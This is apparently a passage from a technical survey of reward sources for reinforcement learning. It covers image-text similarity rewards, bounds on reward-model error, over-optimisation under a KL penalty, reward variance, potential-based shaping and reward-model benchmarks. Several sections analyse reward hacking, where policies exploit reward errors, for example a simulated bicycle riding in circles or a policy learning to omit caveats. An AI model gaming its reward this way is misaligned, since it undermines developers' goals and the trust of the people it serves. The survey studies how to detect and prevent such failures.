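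$$r_i = \big(F(s_i) - F(s_0)\big) \cdot \big(L(x) - L(x_0)\big)$$

In a simplified example, each embedding has two numbers, one for the presence of a drawer and one for how open it is. The first image is (0.9, 0.1) and a later one is (0.9, 0.4), while "open the drawer" is (0.8, 0.5) and "close the drawer" is (0.8, −0.5). The images differ by (0, 0.3) and the instructions by (0, 1.0), so the drawer's presence cancels out and the reward is 0.3. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers without such clear meanings, and an arm that blocks the camera's view could shift the image's embedding in the rewarded direction. The paper uses these noisy rewards only to pretrain a policy, which then learns the final task from a different reward.

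Cao and colleagues describe a version that converts similarity into a yes-or-no reward. It compares the image with several descriptions and calculates the probability that the goal is the best match:

$$p = \frac{e^{f(o_t) \cdot g(l)/\tau}}{\sum_{l'} e^{f(o_t) \cdot g(l')/\tau}}$$

The reward is 1 if $p$ exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose an image scores 0.30 for "an open drawer" and 0.26 for "a closed drawer". The probability of an open drawer is 88% with the temperature $\tau$ at 0.02, but only 60% with it at 0.1. If the threshold is 80%, the robot earns the reward at the first temperature but not at the second. A person still has to set both the temperature and the threshold, and a poor setting can cause false positives.

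A single image may not show whether the robot opened the drawer or the drawer was already open. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* describes RoboCLIP, which compares a video of the whole episode with the task description. This takes one calculation per episode but makes the reward sparse again. VIPER uses no language. It gives a high reward when a video-prediction model assigns a high probability to the robot's behaviour, so the reward depends on the videos in the model's training data. A vision-language model can also judge images or video directly and give its score in words, but running a large model takes more computation.

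### Comparing the routes

In the table, one answer from a chat assistant is one episode, as before, and a drawer episode is 500 steps. "Human labels" includes only labels collected for the reward, not the data used to train the pretrained model.

| Route | Human labels | Model calls per episode | Access to simulator state | Who can inspect the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judging, single scores | None | 1 per answer, or up to 500 for the drawer | Not needed if the judge reads text or images | Anyone can read the prompt, but it doesn't explain each score |
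| Direct judging, pairs | None | 3.5 per answer in a group of eight | Not needed if the judge reads text or images | Anyone can read the prompt, but it doesn't explain each choice |
| Preference labels | None for harmlessness and 135,296 for helpfulness in Bai and colleagues' work | None from the labeller; the reward model scores each answer | Not needed if the labeller reads text or images | Anyone can read the principles and labels, but not the reward model |
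| Reward code | None, but Eureka needs a fitness function | None | Needed | Anyone who can read the code |
| Trained and reasoning judges | None in Liu and colleagues' work; preference labels and written critiques in other work | 1 per answer for single scores, with up to about 1,000 tokens of reasoning on average | Not needed if the judge reads text or images | Anyone can read the reasoning, but it may not explain the verdict |
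| Image-text or video-text similarity | None | 1 small-model pass per image, or 1 per video | Not needed | People can check scores against the video, but can't read the rule |

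## What theory predicts about errors in the reward

Each of these methods can produce a wrong reward, and we can work out some of the consequences before training a policy. These consequences depend mostly on whether more data reduces the error and whether the policy can reach the behaviours that the reward scores wrongly.

### Errors that labels remove and errors that remain

A learned reward model improves as people label more comparisons. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, work out how fast. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the situation $s$ and the action $a$:

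$$r(s,a) = \theta^\star \cdot \phi(s,a)$$

For a chat assistant, the features $\phi$ would come from a pretrained language model with its last layer removed, so the labels only have to determine the $d$ weights in $\theta^\star$. Zhu and colleagues also assume that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, and that the features and weights have a limited size. After $n$ comparisons, the fitted weights $\hat\theta$ then satisfy, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

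$$\lVert \hat\theta - \theta^\star \rVert_{\Sigma} \le C \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many labels, and doubling the number of features roughly doubles the labels needed for the same error. The constant $C$ grows exponentially with the largest reward the assumptions allow, because when one clip is far better than the other, nearly everyone picks it, and the labels contain very little information about how much better it is. Raising that limit from 1 to 5 multiplies the error bound by about 30, and so multiplies the number of labels needed by almost 900. These figures come from an upper bound, so the real number of labels needed may be much smaller.

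An off-the-shelf judge needs no labels, so we cannot reduce its errors by increasing $n$. Averaging its replies over many calls reduces only its random errors.

Suppose, for example, that the learned model's error is $4/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of labels, and the judge's error is fixed at 0.1. With 400 labels the learned model's error is 0.2, twice the judge's. The two are equal at 1,600 labels, and at 6,400 the learned model's error is 0.05, half the judge's. If the judge's error were 0.05 instead, the learned model would need 6,400 labels to match it, four times as many.

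The crossover may also never happen. The bound describes convergence to the reward implied by the labels, so if labellers consistently favour evasive refusals, the learned model converges to a reward that favours such refusals too. A consistent labelling error of 0.1 or more would keep the learned model less accurate than this judge, however many labels it had. The same applies if no weighted sum of the features can match the true reward. If the judge labels the comparisons, extra labels only bring the reward model closer to the judge's reward. Training the judge on human labels could in principle combine the two advantages, since training would start from roughly the judge's current error and the labels could then reduce it, but the bound doesn't cover that case.

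### Why a low average error is not enough

The subscript $\Sigma$ in the bound means that error in a given direction counts only to the extent that the labelled comparisons vary in that direction. If no labelled pair differs in some feature, the weight on that feature can be completely wrong without adding to the error in the bound.

Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which the policy that picks the action with the highest fitted reward stays at least 0.1 below the best policy on average, however many comparisons the dataset contains. This can happen if, for example, people compare actions A and B thousands of times but compare C with D only once. If that one label is wrong, C may get the highest fitted reward, and more labels on A and B will not correct the error.

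A low prediction error in a learned reward function does not guarantee low regret after optimisation. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) makes this general point, as summarised in *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Regret is the true reward that a policy loses compared with the best possible policy.

A short calculation shows why. Let $D(y)$ be the share of the data that consists of behaviour $y$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the reward's average error over the data. Behaviour $y$ contributes $D(y)$ times its own error to that average, so all we know about its error is that

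$$|\hat r(y) - r(y)| \le \frac{\varepsilon}{D(y)}$$

A reward function with a small average error on the data can still lead to a worthless policy. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a worthless behaviour makes up one thousandth of the data. If the reward function scores this behaviour 1 instead of 0 and is correct everywhere else, its average error is only 0.001, but a policy that maximises it may produce the worthless behaviour every time.

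If no behaviour's error exceeds $e$, the policy that maximises the reward loses at most $2e$. A small enough average error $\varepsilon$ therefore does guarantee a good policy, but the guarantee is rarely useful because how small $\varepsilon$ must be depends on the probability of the rarest behaviour. A 100-token answer in which each token had a probability of one half has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. No test set could show that the average error is low enough to rule out a serious mistake on such an answer.

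This happens because optimisation moves the policy away from the answers that the reward model learned from. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model as the policy changes, weighting the old comparisons to correct for the shift. This improved results on summarisation and chat tasks. Reweighting can't help with answers that are missing from the data, but it is possible to cover them by collecting fresh labels throughout training, as Christiano and colleagues did.

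The calculation above also applies to an off-the-shelf judge. Such a judge does not learn from the starting policy's answers, but its accuracy on a benchmark is still an average over a fixed collection of answers.

Zhu and colleagues propose a pessimistic algorithm. The more a policy relies on features that the comparisons cover poorly, the more the algorithm subtracts from the policy's estimated reward. In the four-action problem, the loss then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. This works as long as the data cover what the best policy does, even if they cover little else. The exact method isn't directly practical for neural networks, but Zhu and colleagues see penalties that keep a policy near its starting point as a rough substitute. The exact method can't be applied to an off-the-shelf judge, because there is no set of labelled comparisons from which to compute coverage.

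### How a KL penalty changes the mix of behaviour

With a KL penalty, it is possible to say exactly where optimisation leads. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting policy and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Now consider a policy that multiplies the starting probability of each behaviour by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and then rescales, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

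$$\pi^\star(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^\star(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this for $r(y)$ in the objective cancels $\pi_0$ and leaves

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^\star)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^\star$, so $\pi^\star$ is the best policy under the penalty. Statisticians call this kind of reweighting exponential tilting. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) uses it to describe the shift between the data a reward model learns from and the behaviour it later scores.

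Suppose the starting policy succeeds in 20% of attempts, fails in a plausible way in 10% (by opening the wrong drawer, for example), and plainly fails in 70%. The reward gives these outcomes 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The multipliers are $e^{1.6} = 4.95$, $e^{1.4} = 4.06$ and $e^{0.4} = 1.49$. Multiplying and rescaling gives about 41% successes, 17% plausible failures and 43% plain failures. The success rate has doubled, but plausible failures have also risen by two thirds, even though the reward ranks them below success.

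The table continues the example with weaker penalties. It also includes a reward that ranks the top two outcomes in the wrong order, giving 0.7 to good attempts and 0.8 to plausible failures.

| Penalty $\beta$ | Correct ranking: good / plausible / plain failure | Top two swapped: good / plausible / plain failure |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% / 10% / 70% | 20% / 10% / 70% |
| 0.5 | 41% / 17% / 43% | 35% / 21% / 44% |
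| 0.2 | 68% / 21% / 12% | 47% / 39% / 14% |
| 0.1 | 84% / 15% / 1% | 42% / 57% / 1% |
| 0.05 | 94% / 6% / 0% | 21% / 79% / 0% |

With the correct ranking, plausible failures become more common at first, but stronger optimisation eventually removes them. With the swapped ranking, the success rate climbs from 20% to 47% and then drops back to 21%, while the average training reward keeps rising. An error of only 0.1 on each of two outcomes is enough to cause this over-optimisation. After light training ($\beta = 0.5$), the two rewards give similar results, so an engineer could not easily tell them apart by success rate alone.

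When the penalty is strong, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, so an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average of all the starting attempts. In the example, that average is 0.37 and plausible failures score 0.7, so they become more common. Luo and colleagues test this prediction on robot policies.

Averages become a poor guide when the penalty is weak, because a few very high scores then dominate. Suppose that, under the correct ranking, 1% of the plain failures wrongly score 1.0. These make up 0.7% of all attempts at the start, but the best policy produces them 2% of the time with $\beta$ at 0.5, 18% at 0.1 and 64% at 0.05. They raise the average reward for plain failures only from 0.2 to 0.208, too small a change to reveal the problem. The calculation is the same as in the previous section, except that the penalty now sets a limit. If rewards lie between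 0 and 1, no behaviour can become more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as common, which is 7.4 times at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 22,000 times at 0.1.

The formula describes the best policy under the penalty. Real training may not reach that policy, because a neural network can't adjust each behaviour separately and training often stops early.

### Accurate rewards that barely separate the attempts

So far the trouble has come from rewards that are wrong. A reward can also rank every pair of answers correctly and still be nearly useless for training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to reward variance, which measures how far apart the scores of the policy's own answers are:

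$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\big]$$

Accuracy, by contrast, is the share of pairs that a reward ranks correctly, regardless of the size of the gaps between scores. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount. The bound is proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the reward scores for the starting policy's answers to a prompt, averaged over the training prompts. When the scores are close together, the gradient is tiny and stays tiny for a long time.

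For example, two rewards might score the same four equally likely answers, listed here from worst to best. The first gives 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, which ranks them perfectly. The second gives 0.2, 0.1, 0.0 and 0.9, so it identifies the best answer but reverses the order of the other three, and gets only half of the pairs right. The variance is 0.000125 for the first reward and 0.125 for the second, a thousand times as much. The minimum training time in the bound is therefore ten times as long for the first reward, even though it is more accurate.

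An engineer could fix this by multiplying the first reward by 30, but that doesn't work when the large gaps in reward are between answers that the policy almost never writes. The bare success signal for the drawer is the extreme case, because it is perfectly accurate but its variance is close to zero for an untrained arm.

A further theorem shows that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward under which improvement takes arbitrarily long, and an almost completely inaccurate one that works quickly because it scores one good answer far above all the others. Another shows that a reward that works well for one starting policy can be arbitrarily slow for another. Both proofs assume a policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, and all the theorems assume exact gradients, which real training can only estimate from samples.

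Razin and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. They trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on rewards adjusted to a common scale, with the reward model ArmoRM as the gold standard. One reward was a copy of ArmoRM with the same rankings, and so perfect accuracy, but smaller gaps between scores. Its variance was 0.111, and the policy improved much more slowly with it than with learned rewards that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. For the first couple of epochs, a learned reward even worked better than the gold standard.

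After one epoch, the gain on the gold standard correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and overall accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a few rewards, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but slow to learn from, so the negative correlation is little evidence that accuracy hurts. Accuracy still matters in longer runs, where gold-standard performance with a learned reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell because of reward hacking.

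Razin and colleagues compared four public reward models and found that the best one also depended on the policy. The model that was least accurate on a standard benchmark had the highest reward variance for every policy. It produced the largest gains in its own score, but not the largest on the gold standard.

Group-relative training rescales the scores in each group, which should reduce the problem of small gaps but also amplifies noise. The problem disappears if a program samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, because only the ranking matters. In that case, a perfectly accurate reward is always the best choice.

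### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced potential-based shaping, a way to add partial credit to a sparse reward while protecting against errors in the partial credit. Klassen's (2016) slides of the same title use a bicycle example to show what can go wrong without it. The rider loses 1 point per step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, an engineer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. A circular route with equally many steps towards the goal and away from it then earns an average of half a point per step, forever, so the best policy is to ride in circles. In a 1998 experiment with a reward of this kind, a simulated bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

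The solution is to take the 3 points back when the bicycle moves away. Formally, the engineer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for how promising each state is, and adds to each step's reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Over an episode of $N$ steps, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and everything cancels except the two ends:

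$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting term $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for every policy. If the final potential is zero, or the episode is long enough for $\gamma^N$ to vanish, shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of all policies, including suboptimal ones, stays the same. Ng and colleagues also prove that no other form of added reward preserves the optimal policy in every environment.

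*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) uses a language model's progress score between 0 and 1, multiplied by a constant, as the potential. Errors in the score, in any state, don't change which policy is best. Suppose a model gives a robot arm opening a drawer a score of 0.5 for resting its gripper on the handle. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the arm loses 0.005 points for each further step of resting, and over an endless wait these losses cancel the credit for reaching the handle. The drawer reward generated in *Text2Reward* had a bonus for keeping still that made it best to leave the drawer closed. The same mistake could not have had this effect as part of a potential. Reward code from *Eureka* and *Text2Reward* doesn't have to take this form, so it lacks the guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that bonuses given at every step are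 especially risky because they can reward a policy for delaying the end of the task.

The guarantee can fail if the potential is not zero in every state that ends the episode, and this is easy to get wrong. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) learn a potential from a small vision-language model's comparisons of images and set it to zero in those states. A test problem from Hounwanou and colleagues shows why this is necessary. Two steps forward earn a reward of 1 at the end, staying put gives a reward of −0.1 per step, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Going forward was best under all four potentials they tried, including one many times larger than the reward. But a potential of −5 in the final state would lower the return from going forward by 4.05 and leave the return from staying put unchanged, so staying put would become the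 better choice.

A potential that changes over time can also break the cancellation. *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes during training, whereas Müller and Kudenko cite a proof that it can survive such changes. The outcome depends on whether a state has the same potential when the agent arrives as when it leaves. Müller and Kudenko recompute all stored rewards after each update, so that every step uses the same potential. Hounwanou and colleagues instead score progress towards the current subgoal. When the subgoal changes, their formula scores the state against the old subgoal on arrival and the new one on departure. If a robot arm scores 1 for "grasp the handle" and then 0 for "pull", the two terms don't cancel, and the arm keeps a bonus for finishing the subgoal. Their proof doesn't account for this bonus, so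 a wrong list of subgoals could change the best policy.

Even with correct bookkeeping, shaping is guaranteed only to preserve the best policy, not to speed up learning. *Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge* (2024) points out that shaping can make learning faster or slower. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* helps explain this by proving that, for several common algorithms, shaping has the same effect on learning as using the potential for the initial estimates of future reward. A language model's hint is thus a first guess that experience gradually overwrites. A good guess saves a lot of practice, but a bad one can require so much more that training becomes impractical, even though the best policy hasn't changed.

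Exact cancellation also removes some useful credit. *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment. The robot ends in a state with low potential, so its return is almost the same as if it had never tried. Xu, Sun and colleagues add milestones that preserve credit for partial progress.

Above all, shaping needs a separate reward that is already correct. If the success test for the drawer has false positives, shaping preserves the policy that exploits them. When a language model's judgement is the only reward, as it often is for chat assistants, there is no separate reward whose optimal policy shaping could preserve. And if the policy receives a single score for a whole answer, a potential can only add the same number to every answer to a prompt, which doesn't affect training. Potential-based shaping therefore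 suits robot tasks with a reliable test of success, where the language model only has to make learning faster.

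## Tests of reward accuracy on fixed sets of text

The theory shows what errors in a reward can do, but not how often real reward sources make them. The quickest way to find out is to collect prompts, each with several answers of known quality, and count how often the reward source scores the best answer highest. This requires no policy training, so a test with thousands of answers can take minutes. *RewardBench* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, was the first such benchmark for the reward models behind chat assistants, and RoboRewardBench later applied the design to videos of robots.

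### RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench

RewardBench uses pairs of answers, so guessing scores 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) puts one right answer among three wrong ones, which lowers the guessing score to 25%. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts come from unpublished conversations between people and chat assistants, so reward models are unlikely to have trained on them. Five sets of prompts cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and following exact instructions, such as answering without the letter u. A sixth set contains questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward source does well on this set if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and has no strong preference between right answers such as "red" and "green".

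*RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether a reward source scores answers on their content rather than their style. It pairs a right answer with a wrong one, which often contains only a small error, and varies the length and formatting of both. In easy pairs the right answer has the more polished style, and in hard pairs the wrong one does. A reward based only on style would get every easy pair right and every hard pair wrong.

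The table compares conventional reward models, here called scalar, with both kinds of judge. The RewardBench 2 scores come from Malik and colleagues, and the RM-Bench scores come from *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A dash means neither paper gives the figure.

| Reward source | Type | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | Training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 84.1 | – | – |
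| LMUnit, 72 billion parameters | Trained judge | 82.1 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Off-the-shelf judge | 79.5 | – | None |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 78.4 | 82.6 | 20 million |
| Claude Opus 4 | Off-the-shelf judge | 76.5 | – | None |
| Ai2's model on Llama 3.1 70B | Scalar | 76.1 | – | 350,000 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | Scalar | 75.3 | 70.0 | 80,000 |
| Ai2's model on Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar | 72.8 | – | 350,000 |
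| GPT-4o | Off-the-shelf judge | – | 72.5 | None |
| F/S-RM on Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | Trained judge | – | 88.2 | 20,000 |

A scalar model with 8 billion parameters has the highest average score on RewardBench 2, ahead of a trained judge nine times its size. It also beats Gemini 2.5 Pro on average, but Gemini did better on mathematics, picking the right answer to 89.8% of the questions compared with 77.6% for the scalar model. The scalar model did better on prompts that test for off-topic answers, scoring 98.4% to Gemini's 80.5%. The off-the-shelf judges in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and general-purpose models have improved considerably since then.

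Differences of a point or two on RewardBench 2 are not very informative. Wizwand's *Reward Modeling on RewardBench 2 (test)*, a page that collects published results, listed Gemini 2.5 Flash at 75.9 in January 2026, but Malik and colleagues reported 77.7. They tried two prompts for each judge and reported the better result, which may explain the gap. The same page gives 76.3 to CE-RM-4B, a trained judge with only 4 billion parameters. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling*, which lists results for 188 models, does not class the benchmark as saturated.

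Rankings can also change between benchmarks. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model from the table scored 94.3 on the original RewardBench, above GPT-4o's 86.7, but fell slightly behind GPT-4o on RM-Bench. *PaTaRM* (2025) attributes this kind of drop to overfitting. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two RewardBench versions matched less closely for other developers' models than for their own, which is a similar sign of overfitting.

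### How much the labels contribute

The label counts in the table include labels made by language models. GPT-4o labelled 270,000 of the 350,000 pairs used to train Ai2's models, and the other 80,000 are Skywork's selection from existing preference datasets. Ai2's scalar models were therefore trained largely on a language model's preferences, much like the preference model in Constitutional AI. Wu, Zhang and colleagues describe Skywork's 20 million annotations as "human-enhanced", which leaves unclear how many of them people made.

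Malik and colleagues' experiments suggest that the choice of labels matters as much as their number. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 70.5 after training on the 80,000 selected pairs, 69.4 after training on the 270,000 GPT-4o pairs, and 72.8 after training on both sets. The starting model mattered more than either. A scalar model for text gets much of its accuracy from the language model's earlier training. When the researchers used all 350,000 pairs but started from the pretrained version of Llama, before its developer had trained it to follow instructions, the score was only 64.9. The instruction training therefore added about 8 points, while adding the 270,000 pairs to the selected 80,000 added about 2.

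A fairer comparison uses a scalar model and a judge trained on the same labels. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) made an early comparison of this kind, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Before training, the model chose the right answer in 52% of held-out pairs if it answered immediately and 68% if it reasoned first. After training, the scalar model and the best judges all reached 73% to 74%. Mahan and colleagues report that their judges outperformed scalar models by 10% to 45% on data unlike the training set.

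In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a newer 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained each version on preference data for the same 43,201 prompts. Their hybrid, LatentRM, writes a critique and passes it to a scalar model, which produces the score. Training rewards critiques that help the scalar model predict the correct ranking.

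The first column of results gives Kendall's τ on held-out data from the same sources as the training data. Kendall's τ is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for one no better than chance and −1 for a reversed one. The other columns give the percentage of correct choices on benchmarks from outside the training data. PPE Correctness contains difficult questions with checkable answers.

| Version | Held-out data, τ | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | PPE Correctness |
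|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 0.673 | 75.7 | 86.7 | 61.6 | 65.8 |
| Off-the-shelf judge | 0.497 | 77.8 | 86.9 | 66.7 | 67.2 |
| Trained judge | 0.588 | 81.3 | 86.2 | 75.9 | 64.0 |
| Hybrid | 0.712 | 82.8 | 83.5 | 81.3 | 72.1 |

The scalar model was clearly more accurate than either judge on data like the training data. On both outside benchmarks, the off-the-shelf judge did slightly better than the scalar model without using any labels, so the labels mainly improved accuracy on data like the training data. Training the judge on the labels raised its accuracy on RM-Bench but lowered it on PPE Correctness, to below the scalar model's. The trained judge's advantage over the scalar model on RM-Bench came mostly from mathematics, where it scored 90.9% and the scalar model 71.1%. In code, the difference was only 1.4 points. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller gaps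 could be due to chance.

The hybrid's results suggest that reasoning helps but a written score expresses the conclusion poorly. A judge that writes "7.5" for both answers cannot rank them, while a scalar model that reads the same critique can give them slightly different scores. When the hybrid's written scores put the answers in the wrong order, its scalar model often ranked them correctly.

The strongest evidence that judges can save labels comes from Wu, Zhang and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 examples to choose between two answers, first with a single token and then, in a second stage, after writing out its reasoning. Reasoning raised its average score on RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench from 77.6 to 84.2. Skywork's scalar model, also built on Qwen3-8B, averaged 83.2 with 20 million annotations, a thousand times as many. That ratio is only a rough guide to the labels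 saved, because the two teams chose their data differently and Skywork may not have needed all of its labels. Writing out the reasoning also takes more computation, and without it Wu, Zhang and colleagues' model was about 6 points behind Skywork's.

Neither Wu, Zhang and colleagues nor Lee, Bai and colleagues report results for a range of label counts, so their experiments can't show how many labels each type needs to reach the same accuracy. *Generative Verifiers* reports that judges for mathematics improve as the training set grows and pick correct solutions more often than scalar models. But correct answers in mathematics are easy to label automatically, so saving human labels matters more in some other domains.

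The savings also depend on starting with a capable model. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) trained a scalar reward model and a judge on the same new human data. The scalar model worked when it started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, but the judge did not, so the researchers switched it to a related model that had already learned to reason. A count of reward labels leaves out the human data used in that earlier training.

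### The cost of a judgement

An 8-billion-parameter scalar model takes about 8 minutes to score the more than 7,000 answers in Malik and colleagues' benchmark. *CAMEL* (2026) notes that a judge takes longer the more it writes. Comparing answers in pairs requires further computation, so *IRPM* (2026) proposes training a judge on pairs and then having it score each answer separately.

A model can also reason only when necessary. Wu, Zhang and colleagues' model first gives a one-token verdict, and reasons only if it assigns similar probabilities to the two answers and also gives noticeable probability to irrelevant tokens. This reduced the number of tokens by 22.5% on average with no loss of accuracy. The reduction was 39% on RewardBench but only 6% on the harder JudgeBench. If a policy improved until its answers were hard to tell apart, the method would probably save few tokens.

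### Biases towards style, order and familiar text

Comparing the easy and hard pairs in Lee, Bai and colleagues' experiment gives a direct measure of style bias. All four versions did about equally well on the easy pairs. On the hard pairs, the scalar model lost 25 points, the off-the-shelf judge 20, the trained judge 10 and the hybrid only 2. Length and formatting therefore still affected the judges, but training them to reason before scoring seems to help. The judges also saw all the answers side by side, which makes small factual differences easier to notice, while the scalar model scored each answer alone.

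A judge that sees two answers together may favour whichever comes first, a bias that a scalar model scoring one answer at a time can't have. An ordinary accuracy score can hide this. Suppose a judge always picks the first answer in 20% of pairs and is right in all the others. If the order is random, it scores 90%, but swapping the answers would reverse a fifth of its verdicts. Researchers therefore measure positional consistency, which is how often a judge makes the same choice in both orders. *ReflectRM* (2026) found that training a judge on the quality of its reasoning as well as its verdicts improved both its consistency and its accuracy.

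*RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models on diverse preferences, shows that two sources with nearly the same accuracy can differ widely in ranking consistency. The best scalar model, with 8 billion parameters, chose correctly in 69.97% of pairs, and an off-the-shelf judge with 235 billion parameters did so in 69.77%, but they scored 57.95% and 16.34% on the benchmark's measure of ranking consistency. The large judge was only 3 percentage points more accurate than a judge with 7 billion parameters, so a bigger model is not an obvious solution.

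The wording of the prompt can also change a judge's verdict. To check the factual questions in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of the four answers was most accurate, and discarded any question on which it disagreed with GPT-4o. They later tested the same Claude model as a judge, using a different prompt about the overall quality of the answers. It chose the labelled answer to these questions only 73.3% of the time, even though it had helped to confirm the labels.

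Both types of reward can also favour text from the language model they are built on. Earlier research had shown that judges prefer their own answers. Malik and colleagues found a weaker form of this bias in scalar models, which ranked answers from the language model they had started from higher than other reward models did. During training, the policy and the reward model often start from the same language model, so this bias could reward the policy for what it already tends to write.

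Accuracy scores also can't show when a correct verdict comes with a flawed critique. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, about a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts came with flawed critiques.

### Matched pairs with a planted flaw

Benchmarks can also test specific ways of cheating. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,203 pairs of sound and flawed answers, mostly about law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys wrote or revised the sound answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each one to include a single deliberate flaw, such as an invented authority, a missing step in the argument or the removal of a necessary caveat. The two versions are almost equal in length, so length bias can't explain the results.

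Eight scalar models scored the sound answer higher than the flawed one in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs. Five of the eight did worse than chance in at least one of the 13 categories of flaw. The lowest result was for missing caveats, where a model with 3 billion parameters scored the sound answer higher in only 15 of 70 pairs. A policy trained on that model's rewards would probably learn to leave caveats out. For one type of broken reasoning, however, six of the eight models got every pair right.

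Larger models did not reliably score higher. A 3-billion-parameter model from Skywork scored 82.8%, while models from other developers scored 71.0% (7 billion parameters), 71.8% (8 billion) and 79.9% (20 billion). Within the InternLM2 family, the larger model did score higher, so the training data and the starting model probably account for much of the variation.

A reward model that resists one kind of flaw can still fail on another. An older 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored highest on these pairs but got only 33% of the chat questions right on RM-Bench's hard set, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style. Seven of the eight models did worse than chance there.

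Liu, Bo and colleagues also found a cheap way to repair a scalar model without retraining it. The last layer of such a model multiplies a list of numbers $h$, which represents the prompt and answer, by a list of weights $w$, so the reward is $w \cdot h$. For each type of flaw, they took the pairs in which the model preferred the flawed answer, and averaged the difference between the two lists. This gives a direction $d$ that separates the flawed answers from the sound ones. They then reduced the weights along all such directions:

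$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

Here $P$ keeps only the part of $w$ that lies along those directions, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Since $Pd = d$, the average gap in favour of the flawed answers changes from $w \cdot d$ to

$$w_{\text{new}} \cdot d = (1 - \alpha)\, w \cdot d$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the average gap disappears, and with $\alpha = 1.25$ a gap of 0.4 in favour of the flawed answers becomes a gap of 0.1 in favour of the sound answers. This explains why the best strength was above 1 for all eight models. The edit needed only about 20 pairs for each type of flaw and raised accuracy on the targeted types by 15 to 36 points. Seven of the eight models also improved on RM-Bench's hard pairs.

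This method needs access to the model's weights and a final layer that outputs the reward, so it doesn't apply directly to a judge that writes its verdict. A developer can change a judge's prompt instead. Liu, Bo and colleagues tested only scalar models, so their results don't show whether judges would detect the planted flaws more often.

### From benchmark accuracy to a trained policy

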